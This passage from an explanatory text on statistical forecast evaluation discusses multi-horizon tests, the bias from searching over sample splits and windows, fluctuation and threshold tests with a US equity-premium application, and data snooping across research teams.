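Quaedvlieg proposed two versions. For uniform superiority, the null hypothesis is that the method fails to beat its competitor at one or more horizons, and the test statistic is the smallest t-statistic across horizons. A rejection supports the claim that the method is better at every horizon. For average superiority, the null is that the method is no better on a weighted average across horizons, so a large gain at one month can offset a small loss at twelve months. The researcher must choose the weights in advance. Both versions use a block bootstrap that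 draws the same dates for every horizon. Quaedvlieg extended the model confidence set in the same way.

A method can pass the uniform test without being significantly better at any single horizon. The test's bootstrap centres the loss differential at zero for every horizon, so the smallest of the twelve bootstrap t-statistics is usually negative and the critical value is low. If the method is much better at eleven horizons and only equal at the twelfth, the test can reject the null too often.

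### Trying several start dates and window lengths

A researcher can search over start dates even with only one method and one horizon. Suppose two methods are equally accurate and their loss differentials are independent. If the researcher has 300 forecasts and can choose among, say, ten equally spaced start dates, the test could use the last 30 forecasts, the last 60, and so on up to all 300.

| Start dates tried | Chance that at least one test rejects at 5% |
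|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Late start dates cause most of the problem because the t-statistics for short test periods are less correlated with each other. The correlation between the t-statistics for the last 30 and the last 60 forecasts is only 0.71. For the last 270 and the last 300 it is 0.95, so trying both adds little.

In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (2012), Hansen and Timmermann studied the effect of searching over sample splits when comparing nested models. They found that this search can raise the false rejection rate far above the nominal level, especially with short test samples. In their applications to stock returns and inflation, the conclusion could depend on where the sample was split.

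Their later theory gives a simple formula for one case. Suppose a larger model has two useless extra predictors, the forecasts are one step ahead and the error variance is constant. Let ρ be the share of the sample before the first forecast, and let S be the sum of the loss differentials divided by the noise variance. In large samples, the distribution that Hansen and Timmermann derived implies a p-value of

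½ × exp{−[S − 2 ln(ρ)] / [2√(1 − ρ)]}

whenever S is greater than 2 ln(ρ). With S = 2 and a split halfway through the sample, the p-value is 0.046. This is correct only if the researcher fixed ρ in advance. A test that allows for the search takes the smallest p-value over a range of splits, and compares it with the smallest p-values that useless predictors would produce over the same range.

Window length creates a similar problem. With a fixed amount of data, a longer first window delays the first forecast, so trying several windows also means trying several start dates. Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue proposed two remedies in 2012. One uses the largest test statistic over a wide range of windows and the other uses the average, each with its own critical values.

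The start-date calculation also applies to windows if the models are not nested and estimation error is small enough to ignore. If the windows range from 15% to 85% of the sample, the 5% critical value for the largest statistic is about 2.7, compared with 1.96 for a single window. Rossi and Inoue showed that ordinary tests can reject too often after a search over windows, and can miss real predictive ability if the researcher tries only one window and it is unsuitable. They applied their tests to exchange-rate models, where published results often conflict.

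### Averages that hide reversals

Which method forecasts better can change during the test period, as in the UK inflation study by Chen and colleagues. In the US study by Medeiros and colleagues, linear shrinkage methods were slightly more accurate than the random forest at short horizons in 1990–2000, but the forest led at almost all horizons in 2001–2015.

Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published the fluctuation test for such changes in 2010. It calculates a t-statistic for the loss differential over a window that rolls through the test sample, and the largest value is the test statistic. The null hypothesis is equal accuracy at every date. If the window covers a third of the test sample, the one-sided 5% critical value is 2.77, higher than the usual 1.645 because the test statistic is the largest from many windows.

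This higher critical value makes moderate reversals hard to detect. Suppose there are 240 independent forecasts and the loss differential averages 0.2 in the first half and −0.2 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.84. The expected statistic is zero for the ordinary test and 2.1 for a window of 80 forecasts within the first half, although the largest value across all windows tends to be higher.

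The fluctuation test works best when one method stays ahead for a long time. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2020), in *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, consider advantages that switch on and off with some observable condition, such as financial volatility. Their model is

loss differential = m + c × (1 if the condition is at or below a threshold, 0 otherwise) + error

and the null hypothesis is that m and c are both zero. Nobody knows the threshold in advance, so the test tries values between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the condition. It then takes either the largest statistic or one of two kinds of average, and simulates critical values that allow for the search.

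In simulations where the better method depended on a condition that varied independently from date to date, the threshold tests had much more power than the Diebold-Mariano and fluctuation tests, which rejected no more often than by chance. When one method had a constant advantage, the threshold tests were almost as powerful as the Diebold-Mariano test.

#### Stock returns in calm and volatile years

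Odendahl and colleagues applied the test to annual forecasts of the US equity premium, the return on shares minus the return on safe assets. They used nine predictors one at a time, with 20-year rolling windows, and compared each forecast with the average premium over the same window. They found no significant advantage for any predictor with the ordinary and fluctuation tests. The threshold test rejected equal accuracy for two of them, the long-term government bond yield and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

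| Predictor | Average loss differential, calmer years | Average loss differential, more volatile years | p-value, largest statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term yield | 0.002 | −0.023 | 0.048 |
| Interest-rate gap | 0.010 | −0.007 | 0.025 |

Positive figures favour the predictor. On this scale, a forecast error of 20 percentage points has a squared error of 0.04. Both predictors beat the historical average in years when the stock market was calmer and did worse than it in more volatile years. The long-term yield's gain in calmer years was small and not statistically significant, so the main finding for that predictor is that it did worse than the average in volatile years.

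The two predictors also have different thresholds. The paper puts 21% of years in the calmer group for the long-term yield and 82% for the interest-rate gap, but these figures appear to be swapped, because the yield has the higher threshold and so more years must fall below it. Swapping them also fits the ordinary test, in which the interest-rate gap did worse than the historical average over the full period.

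The p-values overstate the evidence for a reversal. In the simulations, the version of the test that uses the largest statistic falsely rejected 11% to 14% of the time with 50 forecasts and 6% to 9% with 100, against a target of 5%. This application has 78 or 79 forecasts for these two predictors. The threshold test also allows for the search over thresholds but not for the search over the study's nine predictors. Multiplying the smaller p-value by nine to correct for that second search gives 0.23.

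Even a real reversal may be of little use to forecasters. Odendahl and colleagues point out that finding periods of predictability in historical data does not show that anyone could have recognised them at the time. To exploit the pattern, a forecaster would have to know at the forecast origin whether volatility would be above or below the threshold.

### Many researchers, one history

Corrections within a paper do not account for searches by other researchers. Several of the US studies discussed earlier use the FRED-MD dataset, and their test periods overlap heavily. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues test on 1980–2017, and Medeiros and colleagues test on 1990–2015, so both tests include the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. A method that happened to suit those three recessions would do well in both studies.

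Suppose researchers test 500 methods on similar data, with 120 forecasts each, and 50 of the methods truly have a 10% lower MSPE than the autoregression. With 26% power, about 13 of the 50 will pass a two-sided 5% test. About 11 of the 450 useless methods will also appear significantly better. If journals publish only the successes, nearly half of the published improvements will be false, even if every researcher tested a single method and reported it honestly.

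Researchers also choose methods based on earlier results. Someone who chooses a random forest because it did well on inflation after 1990, and then tests it on the same years, is partly repeating the earlier test. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues estimate how much features such as nonlinearity improve accuracy across many models, targets and horizons, rather than naming a single best model. Their result therefore depends less on one model's luck, but it still relies on one historical record. They repeated the exercise with Canadian data, which is a useful check, although the Canadian and US economies share many shocks.

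White's procedure could in principle account for searches by different teams, provided they used the same data, benchmark, test dates and random draws for the bootstrap. Each team would pass on only the best result so far and the maximum so far from each bootstrap sample. The next team could then add its own methods and update the p-value without knowing which models the others had tried.

A more practical remedy is for the researcher to write down the methods, tuning rules, candidate windows, test dates, loss function and main horizon before looking at any test errors. The paper can still report other comparisons, labelled as exploratory. Fixing the design in advance limits the researcher's own search, but common knowledge about the test period can still influence the design.

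Another option is to hold back the last part of the data until every choice has been made. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998) had such a period in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, a study of rules for trading US shares. The best of nearly 8,000 rules still looked significant over 1897–1986 after a Reality Check, but it did not outperform in the following ten years.

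A final period protects against search only the first time the researcher uses it. If the method fails and the researcher revises it and tests it on the same period again, that period becomes another validation block. The final period also needs to be long enough to detect a plausible improvement. Five years of monthly forecasts would usually be too few to detect the 10% improvement in the earlier example.

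The strongest protection is to record forecasts publicly before the outcomes are known, together with the code and the data vintage. This prevents look-ahead and stops researchers from choosing the test period afterwards, but collecting 120 monthly forecasts takes ten years. The record must also include every forecast the researcher made. The newsletter swindler also sent out forecasts in advance, but fooled readers because each saw only the successful ones.
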